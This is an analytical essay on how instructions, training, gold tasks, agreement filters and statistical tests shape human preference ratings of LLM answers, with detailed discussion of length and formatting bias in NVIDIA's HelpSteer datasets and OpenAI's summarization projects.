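A rater who only picks a winner can prefer the padded answer about boiling eggs without asking whether its paragraph on nutrition belongs there. A HelpSteer3 rater has to decide whether to tick a box labelled "Contains irrelevant information". The answer's length goes into the verbosity score, where neither end of the scale is better. The rater also isn't allowed to mention the other answer in the written explanation, so they can't justify a high helpfulness score with "more detailed than Response 1" and have to say what the detail is useful for.

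The order of the scores may matter too. Wang and colleagues listed helpfulness first in the original guidelines, but HelpSteer3 puts it last, after the four specific scores. Raters who work down the list therefore look for errors and filler before choosing an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed the errors more closely when raters had marked the errors first, which is a reason to prefer HelpSteer3's order.

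Separate scores can still be biased, because one good first impression can raise several of them. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness. They explain that the answers came from stronger models and were nearly all coherent, so their helpfulness depended on their accuracy. But raters who based both scores on one impression could also produce a correlation that high.

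The verbosity score gives a more encouraging result. Its correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that length influenced the raters less. But the answers also got longer, averaging 497 characters in the first dataset and 1,493 in the second, and extra length probably adds more to a terse answer than to a full one. The correlation is also calculated across all prompts, so if hard questions get long answers that are often wrong, that would lower the figure and could hide a preference for the longer answer within each pair.

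An empty tick box can mean either that the rater looked for repetition and found none or that the rater didn't look. Requiring a yes or no on each point would distinguish the two cases, but raters would have to make 24 clicks per pair.

Written reasons give reviewers something to check, but a short reason can leave out things the rater considered. In HelpSteer2-Preference, reasons averaged 483 characters, and 67.7 percent contained words about correctness. HelpSteer3 limited reasons to one or two sentences. The average fell to 215 characters, and the share mentioning correctness fell to 49.4 percent. Raters may have thought about accuracy just as often but had less room to mention it.

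### Whether raters can apply a complex rubric

More criteria also give raters more to disagree about. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an undated blog post, argues that people are bad at judging a long answer against a complex rubric without help. Raters interpret the rubric differently or overlook different things, and some find the task so daunting that they stop trying. The post also describes "criteria drift", a term from Shankar and colleagues (2024) for how people revise their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the answers they see. For example, a rater could start out strict about padding and become more lenient after reading twenty wordy answers.

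The post has no data of its own, but HelpSteer2's agreement figures support it. The table gives the weighted kappa for each score at three stages.

| Score | First round | After changes to the process | After dropping wide disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
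| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

All the raters worked from written definitions of every score, but in the first round they agreed only moderately on helpfulness and barely at all on coherence. The coherence figure is low partly because most answers scored near the top of the scale, and kappa falls when nearly all the scores are the same. That doesn't explain the low agreement on verbosity. Verbosity is harder to judge than it looks, because raters have to compare an answer's length with what the prompt called for, and people differ on that.

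Agreement then rose a good deal. During the project, Wang and colleagues and the vendor, Scale AI, settled questions the guidelines had left open, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation. They also added raters and discarded outlying scores, so the table can't show how much the clearer rules contributed.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether it is easier to score answers one at a time or to compare them. They gave 33 graduate students an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions to rate "quality". The students scored both answers in 720 pairs individually and, at a different time, compared them side by side. Agreement between students was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. But in 12 percent of cases, a student gave one answer the higher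 score and preferred the other in the direct comparison. HelpSteer3 requires scores and rankings to be consistent, which forces raters to notice such contradictions, although they may resolve them by adjusting whichever number is easier to change.

The blog post instead proposes that experts decide which information a good answer must contain, and that a language model then searches each answer for it. This could work well against padding, because a paragraph with none of the listed information would add nothing to the score. However, the method takes expert time for every prompt, and the model may miss a fact that is worded unusually. It also suits factual questions better than requests for a poem.

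### One criterion at a time

A developer can also ask raters about only one quality. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) had six people compare transcripts of AI customer-service agents on friendliness, communication clarity or task resolution. They were instructed to judge the named criterion and "Ignore everything else", even if that meant choosing an agent that had failed the customer. Each definition also included what to disregard. For friendliness, raters were to judge the agent's manner, regardless of whether it had solved the problem.

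Raters judged all the pairs on one criterion in a block. The interface showed them the criterion's definition on a separate screen at the start and the question above every pair. They didn't have to remember which criteria took priority, because they never weighed one against another.

The raters still disagreed often. Chang and colleagues split them into two panels of three, and each panel judged 75 pairs. Two members of a panel agreed on 67.6 percent of pairs on average, with a mean kappa of 0.35. Kappa between two raters ranged from 0.12 to 0.63. All three members agreed on about half the pairs. Agreement was higher on the 41 pairs where all three said they were certain. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.545 on those pairs and 0.270 on the rest.

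These figures don't show whether the instruction to ignore everything else helped, because nobody judged the same transcripts for overall quality. The transcripts were also longer and messier than most chatbot answers. The raters were software engineers and researchers at the company where Chang and colleagues work, so the results may not apply to hired raters.

Raters may also struggle to ignore a quality that is tied to the one they are judging. The two agents in each pair had different hidden instructions, written to make one of them better on the criterion. Chang and colleagues checked automatically whether the agents completed their tasks. Agents told to communicate more clearly also completed their tasks more often, by 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, while telling agents to be friendlier made no significant difference. The same problem would arise with "Which answer is more accurate?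 Ignore length." A longer answer makes more claims, so it has more chances both to be wrong and to include the fact the user needed.

Telling raters to ignore length also can't help when they don't realize that length is affecting their impression. A rater who finds an answer "thorough" may sincerely believe they are judging its accuracy.

Single-criterion rating has a clear advantage for a developer that wants correctness first. It collects separate verdicts on accuracy and clarity, and the developer decides how to combine them, so a rater can't give layout more weight. It costs more because someone has to read each pair again for every criterion. Using a different rater for each criterion costs no more than having one person reread the pair, and it stops the verdict on clarity from influencing the verdict on accuracy.

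### Training courses and gold tasks

Candidates for the original HelpSteer project first did preliminary assignments, including an English assessment, and then took a training course that ended with a test in which they scored 35 sample answers. The guidelines included five example prompts, each with two or three scored answers. In one example, two short summaries of a passage both get 4 out of 4 for helpfulness and only 2 for verbosity. This teaches raters that a brief answer can earn full marks, which is nearly the opposite of what Mercor's sample instructions taught writers.

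Vendors keep checking raters' work after the training course. Scale AI put each HelpSteer annotation through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks, and Wang and colleagues then did their own checks. Reviews catch sloppy work, but a reviewer who sees the rater's score first may confirm it. The blog post describes this effect, called anchoring, in people reviewing a model's scores, and it probably affects people reviewing a colleague's scores too.

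Gold tasks avoid this problem because the project fixes the right answer before the rater sees the task. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used them to train 16 raters, all with at least a master's degree, who compared long AI-written research reports on more than 5,000 questions. Before starting, each rater judged 20 practice pairs whose gold labels the researchers had agreed on after long discussion. Raters had to match at least 80 percent of those labels and then discuss their answers with the lead annotator.

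A 20-pair test with a pass mark of 16 screens out guessers but can't rank competent raters. Someone who chose at random would pass about 0.6 percent of the time. A rater whose long-run agreement with the gold labels is 70 percent would pass about 24 percent of the time, and one whose agreement is 85 percent would fail about 17 percent of the time.

Lv and colleagues asked raters to consider alignment with the user's needs, usefulness, completeness and coherence. They set no fixed weights because they wanted the data to capture how people weigh these qualities differently from question to question. A reader who asks for a comparison of two laws may care most about completeness, while someone with a decision to make may want a clear conclusion. Lv and colleagues also used the preferences to train a model that writes a weighted list of criteria for each question. If raters had applied one set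 of weights throughout, the model could have learned little more than those weights.

In practice, the raters had less freedom than this suggests. When the qualities pointed to different reports, which is when weights matter, the guidelines told raters to prioritize alignment, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. The gold labels also reflect the researchers' own trade-offs, so a candidate who weighed completeness very differently could fail, although the 80 percent threshold allowed four disagreements. Lv and colleagues say the practice round was meant to align how raters understood the four qualities, not to impose a single taste.

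Factual accuracy isn't one of the four qualities. Human reviewers and a language model removed reports with evident errors before the raters saw them. InstructGPT's toxicity task has a similar two-step structure, but here the raters don't do the first step, and nobody asks them to look for errors that the screening missed.

Gold tasks can reveal a length preference only if they include enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better. If the longer answer is better in 16 of 20 pairs, a rater who always picks it scores 80 percent and passes. If the two kinds of pair are evenly split, the same rater scores 50 percent and fails. Planted pairs, such as one correct answer shown with and without three paragraphs of filler, would test for the preference more directly. A project would also have to include pairs in which the extra text is useful, or raters would learn to pick the shorter answer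 whenever they suspected a test.

Lv and colleagues also hid gold pairs in the regular work, as 5 percent of every batch, and paused and retrained any rater whose accuracy on them fell below 80 percent over a window of 50 items. If those items include ordinary pairs, the window contains only two or three gold pairs, and one mistake puts even a good rater below the threshold. If all 50 are gold pairs, a rater has to judge 1,000 pairs to fill the window, about as many as the average rater judged in the whole project. The hidden pairs also came from the calibration set, so raters could recognise them.

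Meta-analyses of performance appraisal, in which managers score employees, suggest that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy more than warning raters about common errors. In frame-of-reference training, raters practise on examples, compare their scores with an expert's and discuss the differences. The practice pairs and discussion in Lv and colleagues' project resemble this method, while their written warnings about length and formatting are closer to the weaker one. Essay marking gives a reason for caution about both methods, because marks tend to rise with length even when trained markers use a rubric. Part of that rise is deserved, since longer essays often develop their arguments better.

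### Dropping verdicts that disagree

Comparing raters with each other takes less work than writing gold tasks, because nobody has to establish the right answer first. For HelpSteer2, at least three people scored each answer, and two more joined when the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest sets of scores, then dropped about 10 percent of samples because the raters still disagreed too widely. Across all stages, they and the vendor discarded about half of the annotations collected. The verdicts in HelpSteer3 were also checked by comparing raters with each other.

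This kind of filter removes slips, such as a rater clicking 3 instead of −3, and much of the effect of guessing. It also removes pairs that depend on taste. Wang and colleagues took a wide split to mean that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. These two problems need different remedies, because a developer would want to keep and correct a pair in which most raters missed an error.

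Dsouza and Kovatchev found that dropping the pairs with the widest splits, about 13 percent of the data, raised the kappa for comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72. Some of that rise was inevitable, since they removed disagreements and then measured agreement. More surprisingly, the pairs that split the students when they compared answers were mostly different from the pairs that split them when they scored answers individually, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the pairs this kind of filter drops depend heavily on how the developer asks raters to judge and who the raters are, not just on whether the questions are unclear in themselves.

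A filter that compares raters with one another can't remove a bias that most of them share. If 70 percent of raters would choose a padded answer over a better short one, a single rater picks the better answer 30 percent of the time, but a majority of five picks it only 16 percent of the time. If 70 percent preferred the better answer, the majority of five would be right 84 percent of the time. Adding raters and dropping outliers both strengthen whichever view is more common.

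The filter can also penalise the best raters. For HelpSteer2, Scale AI removed annotations by people it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. Most of them were probably careless, but a rater who looks up dates while colleagues judge by tone will also often disagree with them. Before removing such a person, a vendor could check their results on gold tasks or read their written reasons. A reason such as "Response 2 connects the red cable to the negative terminal" takes a minute to verify. If it is right, the colleagues who missed the mistake need retraining.

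Lv and colleagues relied less on automatic removal. They took a majority vote of at least three raters and discarded a pair only if a fourth rater left it without a majority. The lead annotator audited a random 2 percent of finished pairs and every pair on which raters had reported low confidence. Such an audit can find a bias the raters share, if the auditor doesn't share it. But a rater impressed by a long report is likely to report high confidence, so the low-confidence audit would miss the verdicts that most need checking.

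### Time, pay and raters who use AI

Some projects try to slow raters down. Lv and colleagues had raters write down what the question required, read both reports in full, and then compare them quality by quality before choosing. The researchers recommended spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and they flagged any pair finished in under three minutes and had it judged again. Raters could judge at most 30 pairs a day.

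The three-minute limit stops only the most obvious skimming. Lv and colleagues paid per pair, at a rate above the local minimum wage for the expected reading time. A rater who took four minutes would avoid the flag and earn roughly three times as much per hour as one who followed the instructions. A rater could also open the page, wait and then choose in seconds. Writing down the user's needs first is probably the better safeguard, because it gives raters something to check extra text against and leaves a record for reviewers.

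Chang and colleagues gave nearly the opposite advice, suggesting about a minute per pair and warning that "it might hurt to think too much". That may suit judgments of friendliness, where a first reaction is close to what the developer wants to know. It would be a poor rule for judging accuracy, because raters can't check several claims in a minute.

HelpSteer3 treats pay more as a matter of fairness than of accuracy. Scale AI sets rates by project, skill and regional cost of living. Translated's active raters earn at least their local minimum wage and can appeal against bad reviews. Appeals matter for accuracy too, because they let careful raters explain themselves when the checks wrongly flag them. A bonus for correct verdicts would reward accuracy more directly, but a project can pay one only where it knows the right answer. Raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task had such a bonus and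 still made many mistakes.

Raters under time pressure may also turn to a chatbot. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects described a ban on AI tools, and two said people had been fired for breaking it. One said colleagues used AI "all the time". Another shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes offenders. Some of these projects have more than 10,000 contractors, so a few accounts can't show how common the practice is.

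According to an internal document that Cox describes, people who review contractors' work are not allowed to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and they are not allowed to tell a contractor why they are suspicious. These signs appear mainly in written text, so a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then writes the reason themselves would show few of them. The uniform wording that HelpSteer3 requires could make detection harder, because reasons that raters wrote themselves may look machine-written.

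Raters' use of AI also undermines the filters. If three raters paste the same pair into the same chatbot, they are likely to return the same verdict. The project will then record strong agreement among three independent people, although the developer has paid for three opinions and received only one. This is a problem even if the chatbot favours length no more than the raters would have, as was the case with GPT-4 in Hu and colleagues' test.

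A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", according to the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. One anonymous account is not enough to tell how many raters do this.

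One bad rater can have a large effect on the verdict for a single pair. If three raters each choose the better answer 80 percent of the time, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. Replacing one of them with someone who chooses at random lowers that to 80 percent. Replacing one with someone who recognizes the better answer just as often but deliberately chooses the other lowers it to about 70 percent. NVIDIA's filter would limit the damage, because it discards a pair that one rater scores −3 and the other two score 2.

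Gold tasks should quickly expose raters who choose at random or sabotage deliberately, as long as they can't tell which tasks are tests. Random choices match about half the gold labels, and deliberate sabotage matches hardly any. A rater who glances at each pair and picks the longer answer is much harder to catch. That rater will often agree with colleagues, will get many gold tasks right unless the developer has balanced them for length, and can honestly tick every box that takes only a quick look to check.

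## Whether raters followed the new instructions

A developer that has rewritten its guidelines needs to know whether raters' verdicts now fit the new rules, and whether the new wording caused any change. To prove both, it would need pairs of answers with a correct verdict fixed in advance, and a second group of raters judging the same pairs in the same weeks under the old wording. It would assign raters to the groups at random, so that people who already disliked padding weren't all in one group, and keep the prompts, models, vendor and pay the same for both. None of the projects below met all of these conditions.

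### Planted pairs

The developer knows which answer in a planted pair is better because they built the pair, for example by adding filler to a copy of a good answer.

Testing how raters respond to confidence requires two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, both answers give the same wrong date, but only one adds "I think". In the second, both sound equally sure, but only one gives the right date. A rater who puts correctness first should react strongly to the date and much less to the tone. To test the effect of formatting, the developer shows raters the same text with and without headings.

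The order of the two answers has to be random, because if the padded copy always came second, an effect of reading order would look like a preference for padding. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6 percent of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5 percent. Much of the gap came from slight preferences, which favored Response 2 in 18.5 percent of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer a rater reads last leaves a stronger impression.

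The following example is invented. A developer plants 400 padded copies, each next to its original, in the last month of the old guidelines, and another 400 in the first month of the new ones. Raters choose the padded copy 62 percent of the time in the first month and 53 percent in the second. The usual test for whether two shares differ by more than chance is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

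Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs, and p is the share in both months combined, 0.575. The result is 0.09 / 0.035, or about 2.6. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear in about 1 in 100 such comparisons, so the developer might conclude that the new wording worked.

However, the developer also kept a parallel group on the old text and gave it the same number of planted pairs. That group went from 62 percent to 58 percent without seeing a new rule. Its raters may have improved with practice, heard a reviewer complain about long answers, or begun to recognise the planted pairs. The effect of the new text is the part of the fall that the parallel group doesn't share:

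(62 − 53) − (62 − 58) = 5 points

This estimate combines four shares, each with its own sampling error, so its standard error is larger, about 4.9 points. That lowers z to about 1.0, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in three. If the developer assigned the groups at random, it can compare just the second-month shares, 53 and 58 percent. This comparison is more precise because it involves only two shares, but z is still only about 1.4. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 5-point effect, the developer would need about 1,500 planted pairs per group with the two-share comparison, or about 3,000 pairs for each share with the four-share one.

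Those figures assume independent verdicts, but verdicts by the same rater are correlated. Suppose 20 raters judged 20 planted pairs each, and the correlation within each rater's verdicts is only 0.1. The variance is then multiplied by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9, and the first comparison's z falls from 2.6 to about 1.5. Having many raters judge a few planted pairs each gives more reliable results than having a few raters judge many.

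Whether 53 percent is a good result depends on the instructions raters were given. Under "give no credit for padding", raters who ignored the extra text would choose each copy about half the time, so 53 percent is close to full compliance. HelpSteer3's guidelines go further by lowering the clarity score for irrelevant text and breaking ties in favour of the shorter answer. Raters who followed them would nearly always choose the original, so 53 percent would be a clear failure.

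The developer also needs pairs in which the extra text is useful, because otherwise it can't tell whether raters are judging better or have just started to prefer short answers. Suppose that in the same invented project, raters chose the longer answer in 90 percent of these pairs under the old guidelines and 81 percent under the new ones. That is the same 9-point drop as in the padded pairs, so raters are choosing the shorter answer more often without getting better at telling padding from useful detail. A successful rule would have lowered the 62 percent for padded pairs and left the 90 percent unchanged.

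Planted pairs also look like a test when the two answers match word for word for half a page, and raters may judge them more strictly than ordinary work. A developer can disguise the pairs by having a model reword one copy, but then the copies differ in more than length.

### Estimating the effect of length in ordinary verdicts

A regression avoids this problem by using the verdicts that raters record anyway. It estimates how much length affects the verdict when quality is equal, and whether that effect changed with the guidelines:

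ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b(q_A − q_B) + c(ln L_A − ln L_B) + dN(ln L_A − ln L_B)

P is the probability that the rater chooses answer A over answer B, q is a quality score for each answer, and L is its length in words. N is 0 for verdicts under the old guidelines and 1 for verdicts under the new ones. A computer finds the values of a, b, c and d that fit the verdicts best:

- a is any leaning towards the answer in position A
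- b is the response to quality
- c is the pull of length under the old wording
- d is the change in that pull under the new wording

For example, if c is 0.5 and d is −0.3, a rater with no bias towards either position who compares two equally good answers, one twice as long as the other, chooses the longer one about 59 percent of the time under the old guidelines and about 53 percent under the new ones. The model uses logarithms so that 200 words against 100 counts the same as 1,000 against 500. As with planted pairs, d measures the effect of the new wording only if a parallel group kept using the old guidelines.

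The quality score is the weak point. If it comes from the same raters, their liking for length may already have raised the scores of long answers, which would make the estimate of c too low. For the first HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues used a regression to predict each answer's helpfulness score from its scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the four together explained 73.0 percent of the variance. Correctness alone, which has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, explains 72.7 percent (0.8525²), so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points. Raters may still have cared about length, because one rater gave each answer all five scores, and the correctness score could include credit for length.

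Scores from independent experts could instead make c too large. If the experts overlook something useful in the longer answers, the regression attributes its value to length. A developer could fit the model with each set of scores, and the true effect would probably lie between the two estimates.

### What agreement figures show

Raters can share a bias, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that they followed the guidelines. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose the labelers who produced the training data partly through a screening test, and those labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time. If agreement measured how well people applied the instructions, the screened group should have agreed more often. The unscreened group may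 have judged easier comparisons or relied more on features that anyone can see.

Filtering makes agreement figures even harder to interpret. HelpSteer3's weighted kappa of 0.890 covers only verdicts that passed NVIDIA's filter for wide splits, and that filter can produce high agreement even from random ratings. If three raters pick at random among the six verdicts from −3 to 3, 60 of the 216 possible combinations span two points or less and survive the filter. The weighted kappa among those survivors is about 0.8 (0.83 if the step from −1 to 1 counts as two points, 0.76 if it counts as one), because the filter removes nearly every case in which raters prefer different responses.

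Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics, and 0.897 for code. The science raters needed a relevant degree and the general raters didn't, but the same filter applied to both, so these similar figures aren't reassuring.

The kappa before filtering and the share of pairs removed are more informative. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the unfiltered kappa was 0.489, well above the zero that guessing would produce, so those raters shared a view of what makes an answer better. The filter removed about 10 percent of tasks, but would have removed 72 percent if three raters had guessed on each. This comparison slightly overstates the raters' agreement, because a pair with five verdicts always passes the filter. At least three of the five must favour the same answer, and verdicts on the same side are never more than two points apart.

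### Shortcuts in OpenAI's summarization work

Agreement between raters and the people who wrote the instructions is better evidence, because the writers know what they meant. OpenAI measured this agreement in an early project on summaries, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Labelers hired through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or news article. They worked from written instructions and about 100 example comparisons made by the researchers.

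The labelers learned part of what the researchers wanted. They agreed with the researchers on 46 percent of the comparisons of Reddit summaries, and on 38 percent of the comparisons in a separate task, choosing the most positive continuation of a story. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, but the researchers agreed with each other only about 60 percent of the time. With a correction for chance like the one in Cohen's kappa, the labelers' agreement with the researchers was about 0.28 on summaries and 0.17 on stories, compared with 0.47 among the researchers.

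The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying, which the summaries show they had learned to favour. The model trained on their choices copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summary, for 97 percent of Reddit posts and 89 percent of news articles.

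Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that labelers followed the rule to penalise mistakes and so ended up favouring copying, the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit and 30 news summaries from each model, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries.

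The other explanation is that labelers were checking for copying, which takes seconds, instead of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues think this is needed to explain why human summaries lost so badly, and they concluded that the labelers had judged a different kind of quality from the one intended. A rater's verdict can therefore match an accuracy rule even if the rater checked no facts. The shortcut is harmless when the copied text is also the best text, but it fails when an accurate paraphrase covers the main point and the copied sentences miss it. Planting a pair like that among the comparisons would distinguish between the two explanations.

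Telling raters to put correctness first when judging chatbot answers could lead them to take similar shortcuts. Most prompts come with no source text to compare against, so a hurried rater might treat exact figures, named studies or links as signs of accuracy. If the rater's written reasons mentioned correctness, the verdicts would still seem to follow the instruction.

Ziegler and colleagues trained their model while the labels were still arriving. By the time they or Scale AI found that a labeler was doing poor work, some of that person's choices had often already gone into training. They recommended collecting labels in batches to leave time to check each batch before using it. A developer testing a new guideline has the same reason to hold back the first batch until the results from the planted pairs are in.

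#### Closer supervision

OpenAI supervised its labelers more closely in its next project on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers trained new labelers with detailed instructions, kept a channel open for questions and gave feedback on their work. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (±2 points). Researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (±4 points), so the labelers matched the researchers' judgment as closely as another researcher would have.

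The rise from 46 to 77 percent overstates the improvement because these labelers compared two summaries, so guessing would have given 50 percent. With the same correction for chance, agreement rose from about 0.28 to 0.54. That is still a large gain, but the researchers changed the supervision, instructions and task format together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

High agreement between labelers and researchers didn't remove the effect of length. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones, and that labelers preferred them partly because they were longer. The task allowed only 24 to 48 tokens, and at that size a few more words may add a fact that the reader needs. The labelers may have been right, but nobody could tell from their verdicts whether they had rewarded the fact or the extra words. Researchers who also liked fuller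 summaries would have agreed with them either way.

Stiennon and colleagues therefore corrected for length with a regression. Their model predicted which summary labelers would prefer from the systems that wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio between their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero estimated how often one system would beat another if their summaries were equally long. The system trained on human feedback still beat the one trained only to imitate human summaries at every length, so length explained only part of the labelers' preference. Like Arena's style control, this correction was made after the labelers had chosen, so it doesn't show how they would have chosen if their instructions had included a rule on length.

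#### An instruction to judge summaries by their budget

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI told labelers to judge each summary relative to its length. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, for example, they were to treat each length as the writer's budget and choose the summary that used its budget better. Length had no significant effect on the labelers' judgments, and the researchers dropped the statistical correction for length that Stiennon and colleagues had needed.

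This is the closest of these cases to a before-and-after test of a length rule, and the result is encouraging. But nobody judged the book summaries without the rule, and the texts were passages from books instead of Reddit posts. The researchers also capped summaries at 128, 192 or 384 tokens, depending on how much of the book they covered, and cut any that ran over before labelers saw them. An effect of length is harder to detect when lengths vary less, so a result that isn't significant may mean only that the data were too limited to detect the effect.

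The wording may have helped because it gives raters a concrete task, checking what each sentence contributes, whereas "ignore length" requires them to suppress an impression. In the earlier example about boiling eggs, a rater using the budget rule would notice that a third of the padded answer was about nutrition.

The budget rule wouldn't replace HelpSteer3's rules, though. It makes length neutral, so when a question needs only 50 words, an 800-word answer that uses its words well could still beat a 50-word one. The project sets the length of book summaries in advance, but for most chatbot prompts the rater also has to judge how long the answer should be.

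### The three HelpSteer releases

NVIDIA's three datasets allow comparisons over time, though the company changed much more than the wording between them. The fall in the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness, from 0.26 in the first release to 0.06 in the second, holds up in two other measures. A correlation shrinks when scores bunch together, and the verbosity scores did bunch together somewhat, so the slope is a fairer comparison:

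slope = r × (standard deviation of helpfulness) / (standard deviation of verbosity)

In the first release, an answer that scored one point higher for verbosity scored 0.27 points higher for helpfulness on average. In the second, the difference was 0.10. The correlation between helpfulness and answer length in characters, which doesn't depend on raters' judgments of verbosity, also fell, from 0.20 to 0.08.

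New guidelines are unlikely to have weakened the link between length and helpfulness in the second release. Wang and colleagues took the guidelines mainly from the first release and clarified edge cases during the work. They replaced most of the prompts, and the average prompt shrank from 2,492 characters to 713 as chat messages replaced long business documents. One model wrote all the answers in the first release, and several families of models wrote those in the second. The number of raters per answer rose from one to at least three. The changes in prompts, models or number of raters could each have weakened the link, and no group of raters followed the old process for comparison.

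#### Length and layout in HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3 had a rule that length should rarely affect the ranking, but the preferred answers were still longer than the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues compared the two groups in each part of the dataset.

| Prompts | Vendor | Extra length of preferred answers | Headings per answer (preferred / rejected) | Bold passages per answer (preferred / rejected) |
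|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | 8.7% | 0.12 / 0.04 | 3.5 / 2.3 |
| Science and mathematics | Scale AI | 10.6% | 0.26 / 0.12 | 4.3 / 3.0 |
| Code | Scale AI | 19.4% | 0.29 / 0.13 | 2.8 / 1.7 |
| Multilingual | Translated | 3.6% | 0.33 / 0.09 | 3.0 / 1.7 |

The gaps in length are modest. For general prompts, the preferred answer was 145 characters longer on average, while a typical answer had more than 1,700. The relative gaps in headings are much larger, but the underlying numbers are small because most answers had no headings.

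None of this shows that raters broke the guidelines. HelpSteer3's guidelines let them reward relevant explanation and appropriate layout. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer answers may have held more relevant information and that formatted text looked better on the rating platform. They also point out that the general raters weren't specialists. A beginner may find background useful that an expert would call padding, and the guidelines leave raters to imagine which kind of user is asking.

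The code prompts show why a length gap is hard to interpret. They have the largest gap, at 19.4 percent, but some of it may come from raters following NVIDIA's extra instruction to check for comments, which make code longer.

The vendors' raters also differed, although their instructions were mostly the same. Translated's raters gave milder verdicts than Scale AI's and showed the smallest preference for length but the largest relative preference for headings, though they judged different prompts in different languages.

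Pairs that raters consider tied would make a better test, because the guidelines specify which answer should win them. HelpSteer2-Preference already told raters to prefer the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied. Among its pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. The data is public, so anyone can count how often the shorter answer won. If raters followed the rule, the shorter answer should have won clearly more than half of the pairs that were also equal on the other scores.

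#### What raters wrote about length

The reasons raters wrote also give some evidence of what they considered. Words about length or detail appeared in 46.5 percent of the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference and in 31.2 percent of those in HelpSteer3. The drop may partly reflect shorter reasons, since HelpSteer3's were less than half as long (215 characters against 483).

A rough correction for length assumes that keywords appear at a steady rate as a rater writes. If a share s of reasons contains at least one keyword and the average reason is k thousand characters long, the rate per thousand characters is −ln(1 − s) / k.

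| Words about | HelpSteer2-Preference, share of reasons | HelpSteer3, share of reasons | HelpSteer2-Preference, per 1,000 characters | HelpSteer3, per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Length or detail | 46.5% | 31.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

After the correction, words about length became more frequent because raters said more in fewer characters. Words about correctness increased at almost the same rate, so in both datasets words about length appeared about 55 percent as often as words about correctness. If the rewritten order of criteria changed what raters paid attention to, the change didn't show in their vocabulary.

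The same correction for length weakens the case that the instruction on comments raised the share for code to 38.0 percent, because reasons for code were a little longer than the others. Per thousand characters, the rate was 1.9 for code, 1.8 for science and mathematics, and 1.6 for general prompts. The science raters had no instruction about comments, so at most a small part of the difference can come from that instruction.

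The counts aren't very stable. Wang and colleagues first published them in the HelpSteer2-Preference paper, where the same list of keywords found mentions of length in only 4.0 percent of reasons and of correctness in 12.9 percent. A language model that read the reasons found a discussion of verbosity in 23.6 percent. The HelpSteer3 paper later gave a keyword count for length of 46.5 percent for the earlier dataset. The two keyword counts seem to cover slightly different selections of reasons, but that can hardly explain a tenfold gap. The figures are therefore worth comparing only within a single table.

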